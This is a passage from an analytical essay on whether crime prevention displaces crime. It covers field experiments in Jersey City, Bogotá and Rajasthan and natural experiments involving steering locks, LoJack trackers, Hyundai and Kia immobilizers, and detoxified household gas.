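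The first figure is twice Guerette and Bowers's 26 percent, but that doesn't necessarily mean crime has become more mobile. CREST counted studies instead of observations, and a study with several comparisons is more likely to find displacement in at least one of them. If each of three independent comparisons has a 26 percent chance of showing displacement, the chance that at least one will show it is 59 percent.

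CREST's 91 percent figure is probably too high, because evaluators seem to mention diffusion mainly when they see it. In the 44 policing studies that Bowers and colleagues collected, 43 percent of the evaluators reported diffusion, 5 percent reported no diffusion, and the rest didn't clearly address it. Leaving out that last group would give a rate of about 90 percent, close to CREST's figure.

### What these studies can miss

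Most evaluators looked for displaced crime within a short walk of the treated area. Many of the buffer zones in Braga and colleagues' 2019 review extended one or two blocks or about 500 feet, and one extended only 50 meters. Nearby streets are a sensible place to start, since offenders prefer places they know. If crime doesn't rise in the next street, it is less likely to have risen across town. That reasoning applies better to a teenager who steals from cars on foot than to a gang that travels by van, and it hardly applies to internet fraud.

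Displacement over longer distances is hard to detect, as Pease described, because scattered crimes get lost in normal changes in the crime rate. If 80 displaced burglaries scatter across a city that has 10,000 a year, the total rises by only 0.8 percent. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviews 43 studies of projects in medium-sized and large areas and concludes that displacement wasn't common there either. That is some reassurance about moves of more than a block or two, but such studies could still miss small increases spread over a wide area.

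Displaced crime can even make a project look better if it moves to the control area. In the earlier example, crime falls from 200 to 120 in the treated area and rises from 100 to 110 in the buffer. If another 50 displaced crimes go to the control area, raising its total from 1,000 to 1,050, the true net reduction is only 20 crimes. But the evaluator would assume from the control area that crime would have risen by 5 percent everywhere without the project. The standard calculation would then show that the project prevented 85 crimes.

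Evaluations may also miss displacement because many follow offenders only briefly. Offenders may need time to find new targets or learn new methods, or they may simply wait for an intervention to end. During a summer policing initiative in Washington, DC, calls about robbery fell in the target area. After the initiative ended, calls there were higher than before it began, although they had fallen in the control area.

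A count of crimes also doesn't show how much harm they did. In an experiment in England's West Midlands, places that got extra policing had 14 percent fewer street crimes and calls about antisocial behavior than the control places, but their score on an index that weights crimes by severity went up. The lower count therefore doesn't establish that the policing made them safer.

Evaluators have studied changes of method and target much less than changes of place. CREST found only one study that showed displacement to different targets, in which burglars turned from homes to businesses after residents marked their property. In another study, pirates changed tactics when ships and ports became better guarded. After new security measures at the port of Rotterdam, employees began getting cocaine traffickers past security checks or supplying them with access cards. Evaluators who counted break-ins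 around the port would have missed this. CREST considers this lack of research especially important for crimes such as terrorism, where attackers choose their targets, tactics and recruits with care.

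## Field experiments on where offenders go

Most of the evaluations behind those averages tested whether a project worked and treated displacement as a side issue. Researchers designed studies in Jersey City, Bogotá and the Indian state of Rajasthan to find out what offenders would do when police obstructed them.

### Offenders who stayed put

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe the first study they knew of with displacement as its main question. They tried to choose places where displacement could happen easily and be detected if it did, and picked two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with street prostitution and the other with drug dealing and violence. Neither area had a physical barrier around it. Many of the offenders were earning money from crime, so they would presumably feel pressure to continue.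 The surrounding streets had little enough crime for an increase to be noticeable, but enough for a decrease to be noticeable too. The researchers also chose a burglary site, but dropped it because the police didn't carry out the plan there consistently.

The police did much more than patrol. In the prostitution area, two officers worked full time, and police arrested many clients in seven sting operations in which female officers posed as prostitutes. Community groups offered the women social services and drug treatment. In the drug area, a nine-officer narcotics squad moved in where only two officers had worked before, and prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders. Officers had to justify any arrest they made in the surrounding streets, so that those streets would get no extra police attention.

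Twelve trained observers counted incidents on one block at a time, for 20 minutes each. They made 6,129 observations before, during and after the crackdowns, covering each target area, the blocks next to it and a second ring farther out. On the prostitution blocks, they saw about three incidents per visit before the crackdown and one in its first month. After adjustment for citywide trends, prostitution also fell in the two surrounding rings, by 38 to 64 percent depending on the ring and the period. Observed drug activity in the target area fell by 55 percent in the first month. It fell in the surrounding rings too, but it had been so rare there that the decline could be due to chance. Disorder such as public drinking and loud disputes fell by 43 to 64 percent in the rings around the drug area, almost exactly as much as inside it.

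The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom the police had arrested in the target areas. Only three prostitutes and six of the drug arrestees, roughly a tenth of each group, said they had moved. Most offenders lived close to where they worked and felt comfortable there. One prostitute said she could find help if she needed it in an area she knew. Dealers had a stronger reason to stay, because other dealers already controlled the good locations elsewhere. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said, adding that this was how people got killed. In the route-choice model, the next drug corner therefore had a low value for a dealer who might be killed there, even if it looked like an open route on an evaluator's map.

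Offenders more often changed how they worked. Some prostitutes began arranging to meet clients in advance so they wouldn't have to wait on the street. Weisburd and colleagues suggest that such changes may be a net benefit, and they probably were for the street's residents. But the observers could count only what they saw from the street, so they would have recorded this displacement as a fall in prostitution. The change also doesn't fit the hope that the routes left open to offenders will be easier for defenders to watch.

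The surrounding blocks may have improved for several reasons. Some prostitutes quit, and the police took other offenders off the streets for long periods. These people had probably worked on the surrounding blocks too. Offenders also didn't know where the crackdown ended or how long it would last, so they may have avoided nearby blocks, much as thieves apparently avoided the Surrey parking lot that the camera didn't cover.

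The study's weaknesses probably make displacement look rarer than it was. The researchers interviewed people arrested in the target areas, so anyone who had already moved away was less likely to be in their sample. They also had no comparison areas and had to correct for other trends using citywide records of calls to the police. Still, if crime had simply moved around the corner, observers there should have seen at least some of it, and they saw less crime than before.

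### A citywide experiment in Bogotá

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a far larger test of extra policing. Bogotá's new mayor had promised to send more police and city services to the streets with the most crime, and the city agreed to choose those streets partly by lottery. The experiment covered 1,919 street segments, each the stretch between two intersections. The full 2019 working version, *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), reports that patrols normally spent about 92 minutes a day on a street in the experiment. On 756 streets picked at random, they spent another 77 minutes a day for eight months. The city also sent crews to repair lights and clear trash on 201 streets, 75 of which got the extra patrols.

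Bogotá hired no new officers for the experiment. It told patrols to spend more time on one or two of the roughly 130 streets in their area, so each of the other streets lost only about a minute of patrol time a day. Officers did what they normally did, such as checking identity cards and frisking people they found suspicious. They didn't make more arrests on the treated streets than on the others, so any effect must have come from people changing their behavior, not from people going to jail. This makes Bogotá a cleaner test of displacement than Jersey City.

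#### How the researchers looked for displaced crime

The researchers sorted the untreated streets into three bands by distance from the nearest treated street: less than 250 meters, 250 to 500 meters, and more than 500 meters. The closest band was the buffer where displaced crime might appear. Crime was similar in the two outer bands, so the researchers combined them into one comparison group. They could include tens of thousands of ordinary streets as well as those in the lottery, because the police had recorded where reported crimes occurred across the whole city.

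A simple comparison would still have been misleading, because streets in the crowded city center are close to so many candidates that almost any lottery would put them near a treated street, and they probably had more crime to begin with. An evaluator could easily mistake that existing difference in crime for displacement. Blattman and colleagues therefore gave more weight to streets that had been unlikely to land in the distance band they did. They also reran the lottery thousands of times on a computer to see how large a difference could arise by chance. When they left out these corrections, displacement looked much larger and highly significant.

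In a study like this, small increases on individual streets matter because they can add up to a lot of displaced crime. Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, gave an example in an interview with Méndez Beck, published as *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose police eliminate all crime at 50 hot spots that had ten crimes each, and all of that crime spreads evenly over the 20 streets around each hot spot. An evaluator would see a large fall of ten crimes per hot spot and a barely visible rise of half a crime on each nearby street, even though all 500 crimes still happened.

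#### What happened to crime

The published article reports no meaningful or statistically significant reduction in crime. The 2019 version estimates that reported crime on treated streets fell by 13 percent with extra patrols and by 18 percent with better city services, together preventing about 100 crimes in eight months, but either fall could be due to chance. Streets within 250 meters of extra patrols had on average 0.017 more crimes than comparable streets farther away. That is one extra crime for every 59 streets, but there were 52,095 such streets. The researchers added up the effects on treated and nearby streets to estimate the citywide change.

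| Reported crimes in Bogotá over eight months | Best estimate of the change | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crimes | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crimes | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −159 to +43 |

The best estimate is that crime rose by about 2 percent, but each of these ranges includes zero. The fall in homicides and sexual assaults would be about 5 percent of the citywide total and, if real, would easily outweigh some extra theft. The 2019 version emphasized this fall. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention it, although Tobón repeated the figure in his interview after publication. The range runs from 159 fewer of these crimes to 43 more, so the result justifies little more than another experiment.

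The rise in property crime is also too large to be simple displacement. The estimates imply about 40 fewer property crimes on treated streets and more than 1,000 additional ones nearby, so thieves would have had to commit 25 crimes nearby for each one they gave up. Comparison streets averaged about half a reported property crime each over the eight months. At that rate, the police could have displaced only about 440 property crimes from the 882 treated streets, even if they had driven away every thief. Thieves who moved to less lucrative streets might steal more often to compensate, but they are unlikely to steal this much more. Much of the estimated rise is therefore probably due to chance or some other cause.

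The estimate also depends on how the researchers modeled distance. When they replaced the 250-meter cutoff with an effect that fades gradually with distance, the estimates still pointed to more crime near the extra patrols, but with more uncertainty. When they counted how many treated streets were nearby, the estimate pointed slightly toward less crime but was close to noise. None of these methods would detect thieves who crossed the city to a distant street, and the researchers are certain some did.

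The published article can rule out a fall of more than 2 percent in the city's total crime. But if the extra attention had eliminated all crime on the treated streets without moving any elsewhere, the total would have fallen by only about 2 percent. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the treated streets became safer. It mainly rules out large benefits for the tens of thousands of streets around them.

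Reported crime did fall by 45.6 percent on the 75 streets that received both extra patrols and better services, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from CEBCP, a university center for research on crime policy. One treatment may have made the other more effective, as the steel door and the roof guard did in the warehouse example. But 75 streets is a small group, and by chance they had more crime than the others before the experiment began. In the 2019 version, the estimate was not statistically significant unless the researchers adjusted for such differences.

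### Checkpoints that drivers could go around

The Bogotá experiment compared streets with more and fewer patrols, but it didn't test what would happen if the police also covered the places where offenders might go instead. Police in Rajasthan did test this, in a campaign against drunk driving that they designed with Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, 2024). The experiment ran in 2010 and 2011 and covered more than 200 police stations. Each station's chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their checkpoints at the best place. Others rotated among the three on random days, and a control group held no extra checkpoints.

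Drivers had almost no experience of such checks. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven. During the campaign, stations held one to three checkpoints a week between 7 and 10 p.m., for one to three months. At each checkpoint, officers stopped about one passing vehicle in eight and caught about two drunk drivers on average. Drivers who were caught usually had to pay a fine of about $50 and temporarily lost their vehicles, but nobody in the data went to jail. As in Bogotá, any lasting effect must have come from drivers who changed their behavior.

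Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 17 percent and nighttime deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on either. Elsewhere in the paper, Banerjee and colleagues give almost identical figures for all stations with checkpoints, fixed and rotating combined, and say the effect came mainly from the rotating ones. The exact size of the rotation effect is therefore a little unclear, but rotation worked better in both accounts.

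This experiment directly tests a defense that offenders avoid. Suppose a station holds two checkpoints a week. If both are always on the main road, a driver there on a random evening has a 29 percent chance of meeting one, and a driver on either of the other two roads has no chance. If the station rotates them, the chance is just under 10 percent on each of the three roads. Both schedules take the same amount of police work, but only the fixed one leaves a known safe route. Rotation did better even though it sent officers to places that the police chief considered worse, including a third site that usually had less traffic.

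The researchers also counted accidents across each station's whole area, including back roads, so the count included crashes by drunk drivers who went around the checkpoint. This comes close to measuring residual value, whereas counting only accidents on the main road could have made a fixed checkpoint look successful. The area-wide count would still miss a driver who crossed into another station's area and crashed there.

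The number of drunk drivers caught is further evidence of avoidance. It fell at fixed checkpoints as the campaign went on but held steady at rotating ones. If drivers had stopped driving drunk, it should have fallen at both. A decline only at the fixed checkpoints suggests that drivers had learned which road to avoid. The police could easily have misread this decline as a sign that the fixed checkpoints were working.

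A typical control station had a nighttime accident only about once a month, so the accident estimates for each type of checkpoint are imprecise, and the fixed checkpoints may have had a benefit too small for the study to detect. The police records also didn't show which accidents involved alcohol.

#### How drivers learn where the police are

Banerjee and colleagues explain these results with a multi-armed bandit model. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and doesn't know which pays best. With each play he wins or loses money, but he also learns about that machine. In Rajasthan, the choices include driving drunk on one road, doing so on another, or not driving drunk. A driver who takes the main road gets home and also learns whether the police are there. If he avoids it, he is safe from that checkpoint but won't find out when it goes away.

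In a simplified version, a driver who meets the police once stops driving drunk for a while and then tries again. If he meets them a second time, he stops for good. The campaign therefore still has an effect after the last checkpoint, because some drivers are waiting and others have quit. In the experiment, accidents did remain lower for 90 days after the rotating checkpoints ended. Covering several roads should also work better than covering one, if drivers learn quickly and respond.

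A fixed checkpoint is best at the very beginning, when it is in the place with the most drunk drivers and they don't yet know to avoid it, so the speed at which they learn matters. The researchers estimated that drivers learned very fast. Drivers had only weak expectations about checks on their favorite road, so a few encounters changed their minds. More checking pushed drivers away from some places and toward others.

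The fitted model can also be used to plan future campaigns. Given the beliefs drivers held at the start, the best campaign would last 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking all the roads, even those where they least expected it. If drivers had instead known in advance how long and intense police campaigns usually were, the best campaign would last only 20 days and put 90 percent of its checkpoints on the favorite road. The checkpoints would then mainly signal the start of a campaign whose usual course drivers already knew. The experiment didn't test this second policy, but the prediction suggests that concentrating a defense in one place isn't always a mistake.

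### Why the results differ from the reviews

The pooled reviews found that nearby areas more often benefited than suffered, while the best estimate from Bogotá suggests that they suffered. Blattman and colleagues think the earlier studies were too small to settle the matter. Half of all hot spots studies had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. According to the first working paper, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017), a single study of that size can't reliably detect spillovers (effects on untreated places) of even 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, which is several times the average effect in the reviews. Blattman and colleagues calculated that the Bogotá experiment could detect spillovers of 0.02 standard deviations.

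A review can make up for small studies by combining many of them, and Blattman and colleagues accept that the earlier evidence as a whole leans toward diffusion, but they doubt that it is as precise as it looks. In one 2014 meta-analysis, eight of 13 spillover estimates had p-values below 0.001, meaning that results so extreme would occur less than once in a thousand times if there were no real effect. No estimate in the much larger Bogotá experiment had a p-value that low. One likely reason is that earlier researchers treated neighboring streets as independent when crime was rising or falling together across whole clusters of them. If so, the true uncertainty is larger, and the earlier evidence is consistent with either substantial displacement or substantial diffusion.

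The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. Bowers and colleagues gave an optimistic estimate that crime in surrounding areas fell by 12 percent and a cautious one of 4 percent. An ordinary street in Bogotá averaged about a third of a reported crime during the experiment, so a 12 percent fall on the 52,095 streets near extra patrols would have prevented roughly 2,000 crimes, which the Bogotá results rule out. A 4 percent fall would have prevented about 700, which is near the edge of the range consistent with those results. This comparison is rough, because many of the earlier studies looked only one or two blocks away, and any benefit there would be diluted over 250 meters.

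Policing also differed between the studies. In Jersey City, police sent many officers into two small areas, arrested many people and tried to change the conditions that helped crime. In Bogotá, they visited streets more often, for about 15 minutes at a time. In a survey, only 21 percent of people on the treated streets had noticed more police, compared with 13 percent on control streets. Thieves may pay closer attention than residents do, but patrols that few people notice are unlikely to deter many thieves. Blattman and colleagues mention two studies at the opposite extreme, in which police guarded parts of London and Buenos Aires around the clock. Neither found that crime had moved to other areas.

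#### Offenders who still want to commit the crime tomorrow

Blattman and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on motive. A thief who needs money will still need it if a patrol blocks one street, so he can try another. A man about to hit someone outside a bar may calm down if a patrol car passes, and he is unlikely to look for a fight two blocks away. The mayor's office estimated that 81 percent of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. If motive explains the difference, extra patrols should displace theft and prevent some violence, as in the Bogotá estimates.

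The data give this reading only modest support. The estimated changes in property crime and violent crime could each be due to chance. The gap between them is stronger evidence, but in the main analysis a gap that large would still arise about 7 percent of the time if patrols and services affected both types of crime equally. In an alternative analysis the figure is under 2 percent, but that analysis relies on the 75 streets that received both treatments. Blattman and colleagues also inferred offenders' motives from the type of crime rather than observing them, which is why they counted violent robberies as property crimes. Even if the gap is real, displacement may not have caused it, because the estimated rise in property crime is implausibly large.

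Evidence from other studies is mixed. Blattman and colleagues cite Melissa Dell's finding that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased. They also cite drunk drivers in Rajasthan, who still had to get home. In another Bogotá trial, by Nussio and Norza Cespedes, posters stating the number of arrests at a location reduced crimes with a sustained motive there but not crimes of passion. This fits the idea that thieves weigh risks. It also suggests that patrols may prevent violence by interrupting it, which posters can't do.

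The fall in car theft in Medellín is harder to explain. Collazos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, randomly assigned 384 of the city's 967 hot spots to six months of additional patrols. The 2019 Bogotá paper summarizes the results as small direct effects with no clear overall benefit nearby, but it also notes that car thefts fell both on the targeted streets and in places near them. Car theft is usually planned and done for money, so by this theory it should have been among the easiest crimes to displace.

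Jersey City is an even clearer exception, because Weisburd and colleagues chose offenders who would want to keep earning money. Most did want to, but they stayed where they were. A sustained motive therefore isn't enough to make offenders move. They also need somewhere worth going, which Rajasthan's drivers had until the police began checking the other roads. Tobón similarly says that extra policing can work even against offenders with a sustained motive if the profits of crime are concentrated in a few places and can't move. He adds that it can also work if a modest increase in the risk of arrest persuades many offenders to give up.

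## Natural experiments with car locks, household gas and airport screening

The experiments in Bogotá and Rajasthan lasted only months, and the researchers could not trace offenders who moved far away. The results are also weak evidence about attackers as committed as terrorists, and nobody could run a trial that left half of all airports without screening for guns. To study such cases, researchers have to use natural experiments, in which a law, a business decision or an accident changes the defenses of some targets and not others. A natural experiment can cover a whole country for decades, but nobody assigns the change at random, so something else that happened at about the same time may explain the result.

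### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering lock jams the steering wheel when the key is out, so a thief who gets the engine running still can't drive away. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, compares countries that introduced these locks at different speeds. West Germany required them on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and on existing ones by the middle of 1962. In Britain, manufacturers agreed to put them in new models from 1970 and in all new cars from 1971, but owners of older cars didn't have to add them. West German thieves therefore soon ran out of cars without locks, while British thieves could still find them easily.

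Thieves took 20 percent fewer motor vehicles in West Germany in 1963 than in 1960, and thefts stayed at about that level until the end of the decade. In Britain, they took 42 percent more in 1973 than in 1969. In *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (1980), Mayhew, Clarke and Hough used a sample from London's Metropolitan Police district to examine whether the British locks had prevented thefts or merely moved them. Webb reports that new cars made up 20.9 percent of stolen vehicles in the sample in 1969 but only 5.1 percent in 1973, while the risk to older cars nearly doubled.

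Displacement can't explain most of the rise in thefts of older cars. Suppose there were 100 thefts in 1969 and 142 in 1973, and that the sample's percentages held nationwide. Thefts of new cars then fell from 21 to 7, while thefts of older cars rose from 79 to 135, an increase of 56. If thefts of new cars would otherwise have grown as fast as the total, they would have reached about 30, so the locks prevented about 22 of them. Even if all 22 moved to older cars, they would account for only 40 percent of the increase. Car theft was evidently growing in Britain for other reasons too. The figures are consistent with the British locks having had anything from no residual value to quite a lot in those years.

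The Home Office's *Crime as Opportunity* originally reported that car theft in West Germany had fallen by 63 percent. Webb explains that the German police had included motorcycles in the figures before 1963 and left them out afterwards, which made the fall look much larger. The correct figure is 20 percent, but it covers cars and motorcycles together, and the records don't show how much of the immediate fall was in car theft.

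West German thieves could also steal mopeds instead of cars. Mopeds that couldn't reach 25 kilometers an hour weren't required to have a lock. Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles outnumbered car thefts by 1973 and made up 70 percent of all vehicle thefts by 1980, whereas in Britain and the United States motorcycles never made up more than about 11 percent. Some thieves may have switched from cars to mopeds without locks. But the locks may also have worked badly on two-wheelers, since a thief can force the handlebars or lift the front wheel and push the machine away. If thieves did switch, the displacement was probably benign, because a moped costs much less than a car.

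Moped and motorcycle theft later fell sharply when West Germany introduced its helmet law, presumably because a thief without a helmet was now conspicuous. Webb found no sign that thieves went back to cars. He takes this as support for an earlier suggestion by Clarke and Harris that locking every car within about a year had destroyed a "culture" of car theft among young people. If teenagers learn to steal cars from slightly older teenagers, a sudden and complete defense could stop the skill from being passed on, while a gradual one leaves enough easy cars for each new group to practice on. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is one country's theft statistics.

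#### After the older cars were gone

Steering locks should have become more useful in Britain as older cars were scrapped. Only 37 percent of London's cars had one in 1973, and researchers expected 81 percent to have one by 1980. Vehicle theft did grow more slowly from about that time, rising from 169 per 10,000 vehicles in 1980 to 204 in 1990, while thefts of property from vehicles rose from 154 to 319. Some thieves may have switched from stealing cars to stealing from them, but Webb also points to better reporting and the spread of car stereos worth stealing. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later review of vehicle security, similarly credits steering locks with curbing a rise in theft that had begun in the 1960s.

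The locks seem to have deterred some kinds of thief more than others. Owners got back a shrinking share of stolen cars, which suggests that fewer people were joyriding and more were stealing cars to sell or faking thefts for the insurance. The route-choice model would predict this pattern. A joyrider gains little from the car, so a little extra effort is enough to deter him, whereas a professional can spend ten minutes on the lock and still make a profit.

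The United States also put locks only in new cars, from about 1969. In a 1974 FBI survey, cars with locks made up 58 percent of cars on the road but 45 percent of those stolen. Thieves were thus about 40 percent less likely to take a given car with a lock than one without. There was no earlier survey for comparison, and older cars are at more risk anyway, because their owners more often live in high-crime areas and park on the street.

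### A tracker that thieves couldn't see

British thieves could tell from a car's age whether it was likely to have a steering lock, but American thieves in the 1990s had no such way of spotting cars with LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in one of many possible places. When an owner reported a theft, the police switched the transmitter on remotely and followed the signal. They recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60 percent of stolen cars overall.

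Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how LoJack trackers affected the theft of other people's cars. LoJack began in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston after the tracker arrived, by 35 percent in Newark and by almost 20 percent in Los Angeles. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in central cities, every three trackers prevented one theft a year. Those three cars would have had far fewer thefts than that between them, so most of the benefit must have gone to other owners.

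Trackers could have this effect even though only about 2 percent of cars had one after five years. The University of Notre Dame's *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, shows why with a calculation. If 3 percent of cars have a tracker, a thief who takes one car has a 97 percent chance of avoiding them. But a chop shop, a garage that takes stolen cars apart to sell the pieces, might handle 50 cars a year. Its chance of getting at least one with a tracker is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 percent, and with 100 cars it is 95 percent. The police then follow the signal to the shop, and in Los Angeles they broke up 53 chop shops this way. A rare hidden defense is therefore mainly a danger to people who have to attack repeatedly.

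LoJack started in cities with unusually high rates of car theft, at a time when crime rates were changing quickly. Theft might have fallen in some of these cities without the tracker, so the raw declines in Boston and Newark can't all be attributed to it. But Ayres and Levitt found that other crimes didn't change appreciably when LoJack arrived. That makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation, and there was also no obvious shift from car theft to other crimes.

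Car owners in the United States who bought a tracker received less than a tenth of its benefit, as expected of a hidden precaution. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the total benefit of an additional tracker in high-crime areas was up to 15 times its cost, and concluded that far too few people bought one.

#### The same tracker in cars that thieves could recognize

In Mexico, thieves did know which cars to avoid. Ford agreed to install LoJack free in every new car of certain models, but only in four states, beginning with one minivan in 2001. Its dealers advertised which models had the tracker. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to follow four groups of cars. The table gives his estimates of the program's effect on the number of thefts per year, with standard errors, which measure uncertainty, in parentheses.

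| | Models in the LoJack program | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| The four LoJack states | −119 (2) | −298 (236) |
| The rest of Mexico | +22 (5) | +42 (49) |

Theft of the cars with trackers fell by 48 percent. Theft of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 52 percent, but from a much lower starting point, so the 22 additional thefts equal only 18 percent of the 119 that the trackers prevented. In the closest third of those states, up to 320 kilometers away, theft of these models rose by 156 percent, and there was no statistically significant increase farther away. Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that thieves were supplying a market in stolen parts. A Volkswagen door does not fit a Ford minivan, so a thief supplying Ford parts would have had more reason to steal the same model in a nearby state than to steal a different model at home.

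The 18 percent figure counts only thefts of the same models. If the estimate of 42 additional thefts of other cars outside the LoJack states is also right, displacement comes to 64 thefts, or 54 percent. The rest could have moved undetected to other cars inside the LoJack states, because thieves were already taking 3,873 of those cars a year and the estimate for that group is very imprecise. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), concluded that almost all the prevented thefts moved to neighboring states. It used somewhat different data and statistical methods, and found a significant rise in theft of other models nearby. The published version is the better guide, but the change from nearly 100 percent to 18 percent shows how much such an estimate depends on the method.

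The displaced thefts also did more harm than the loss of a car, since more than half of car thefts in Mexico took place at gunpoint. By the published estimate, the trackers still had a clearly positive residual value, with about 97 fewer thefts a year. But they left drivers just outside the LoJack states worse off, and those drivers couldn't buy the trackers themselves.

Owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service after the first year, and only 60 percent did. Thieves couldn't tell which cars still had it. Theft risk was 51 percent lower in a car's first year and 44 percent lower in its second, so most of the deterrence remained after 40 percent of the trackers had stopped working. Ford could probably have achieved nearly the same reduction by putting trackers in a random selection of its cars. It ended the program in 2006 because it needed to cut costs and the trackers hadn't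 increased its sales.

### Hyundais and Kias without immobilizers

Immobilizers, which keep an engine from starting unless a chip in the key matches the car, later became standard almost everywhere, but Hyundai and Kia were slow to add them in the United States. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), from the insurers' research institute HLDI, reports that only 26 percent of the two companies' 2015 models had one as standard equipment, compared with 96 percent of other manufacturers' models. This was the reverse of the lock experiment, since thieves who had mostly lost an easy way to steal cars got it back for one group of them.

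Many Hyundais and Kias lacked immobilizers, but this evidently did no damage until thieves learned about it, which took years. Some of these cars had been on the road since 2011, yet before 2020 insurers received about as many theft claims for the two makes as for the average car. Claims then rose steeply, and HLDI estimated that in Wisconsin they were more than 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019. At the peak, the most vulnerable cars had over 37 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (a vehicle year is one car insured for one year). *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026) found in city theft records that 94 percent of the Hyundais and Kias stolen in 2021 and 2022 were from the model years that mostly lacked immobilizers, up from 80.5 percent in 2019.

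A study led by Jeffrey Brantingham, whose work on crime hot spots came up earlier, found that thefts of the Hyundai Sonata in Los Angeles began to climb in February 2021, more than a year before the trend became famous (reported in Walford 2026, *Hyundai &amp; Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys*). Many people blamed the thefts on videos by teenagers who called themselves the "Kia Boyz", but knowledge of the flaw had apparently spread by word of mouth, so taking down the videos wouldn't have kept it from thieves.

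In February 2023 the companies began offering a software upgrade that stops the car from starting without its key. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the upgrade, and 52 percent fewer whole-car theft claims. They also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in and then failed to start the engine, though a broken window was still a smaller loss for the owner than a stolen car. Each upgraded car got a window sticker to warn thieves off, but many thieves evidently missed it or didn't believe it and, like the Dutch burglars, confronted the defense rather than avoiding it.

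Owners who hadn't installed the upgrade benefited too. Only about 40 percent of eligible cars had it by the end of 2024, but claims for all eligible cars had fallen by around 70 percent from their peak in mid-2023. In the second half of 2024, thefts of cars without the upgrade fell so much that the gap between them and upgraded cars narrowed. HLDI suggests that thieves were losing interest in the two makes altogether. This would be diffusion of benefits through discouragement, as on the British housing estate with the coin meters.

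The national totals don't suggest that those thieves moved on to other makes. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Hit Lowest Level in Decades, NICB Reports* (2026) gives 659,880 stolen vehicles in 2025, after declines of 17 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025. The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen* puts the Hyundai and Kia share of thefts at 21 percent in 2023 and 14 percent in 2025. These figures imply that between 2023 and 2025 thefts of the two makes fell from about 217,000 to 92,000, while thefts of all other vehicles fell from about 816,000 to 567,000. Car theft was declining generally, so these figures could hide some displacement, but not enough to cancel the fall.

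In December 2024 the eligible cars still had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, while the average for all makes of the same age was below two, according to figures quoted in *Hyundais and Kias Are Harder To Steal Now* (Collins, 2025). Brantingham's team found that thieves kept targeting older Honda Civics and Toyota Camrys for 20 to 30 years after the manufacturers added antitheft chips. Based on that pattern, the team expects thefts of vulnerable Sonatas in Los Angeles to stay high until about 2042 and to move into poorer neighborhoods as the cars change hands. Britain's policy of fitting locks only to new cars presumably had a similar effect, since people who could afford a new car got the most secure ones first.

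### When household gas stopped being poisonous

Until the 1960s, British homes used gas made from coal. This gas contained carbon monoxide and was the most common means of suicide. The gas industry then switched to less poisonous gas and later to natural gas, mainly because they were cheaper. Although nobody designed the change to prevent suicide, it became a well-known test of what people do when a familiar method disappears.

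In 1963, 5,714 people in England and Wales died by suicide, 2,368 of them by household gas. By 1975 the total had fallen to 3,693, and only 23 of those deaths involved gas. Deaths by all other methods rose from 3,346 to 3,670. If that whole increase came from people switching from gas, it would offset about 14 percent of the fall in gas deaths, but part of the increase reflects population growth. Most people who would have used gas apparently didn't die by suicide using another method.

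Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell along with the carbon monoxide content of household gas among men and women in every age group. But suicides by other methods generally rose between 1960 and 1971, markedly in some groups. Kreitman still thought a simple causal explanation was likely, because neither better psychiatric care nor volunteer helplines could have produced this pattern.

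The benefit was less obvious in Scotland and the Netherlands, where total suicides didn't fall as much. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, a later article that shares its main title with the 1976 book, concluded that suicides by other methods had been rising there anyway and had masked the effect of the safer gas. They may be right, but a critic could use the same figures as evidence of substitution. The two explanations differ only in what they assume would have happened if the gas had stayed poisonous, which nobody observed.

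Elsewhere, results depended on which alternatives were available. *The Effects of Detoxification of Domestic Gas on Suicide* (1990) examined the United States in the 1950s, when another method was becoming more available as gas became safer. Men shifted to it, but women didn't. *Suicide/undetermined by gases* describes a similar case in Britain in the 1990s, in which removing a different source of carbon monoxide reduced deaths from that source, but the use of another method rose among young and middle-aged men. Substitution can also save lives when the new method is less deadly. An article in New Society (1973) argued that more people were attempting suicide in ways that doctors could treat, which would be benign displacement in Barr and Pease's terms.

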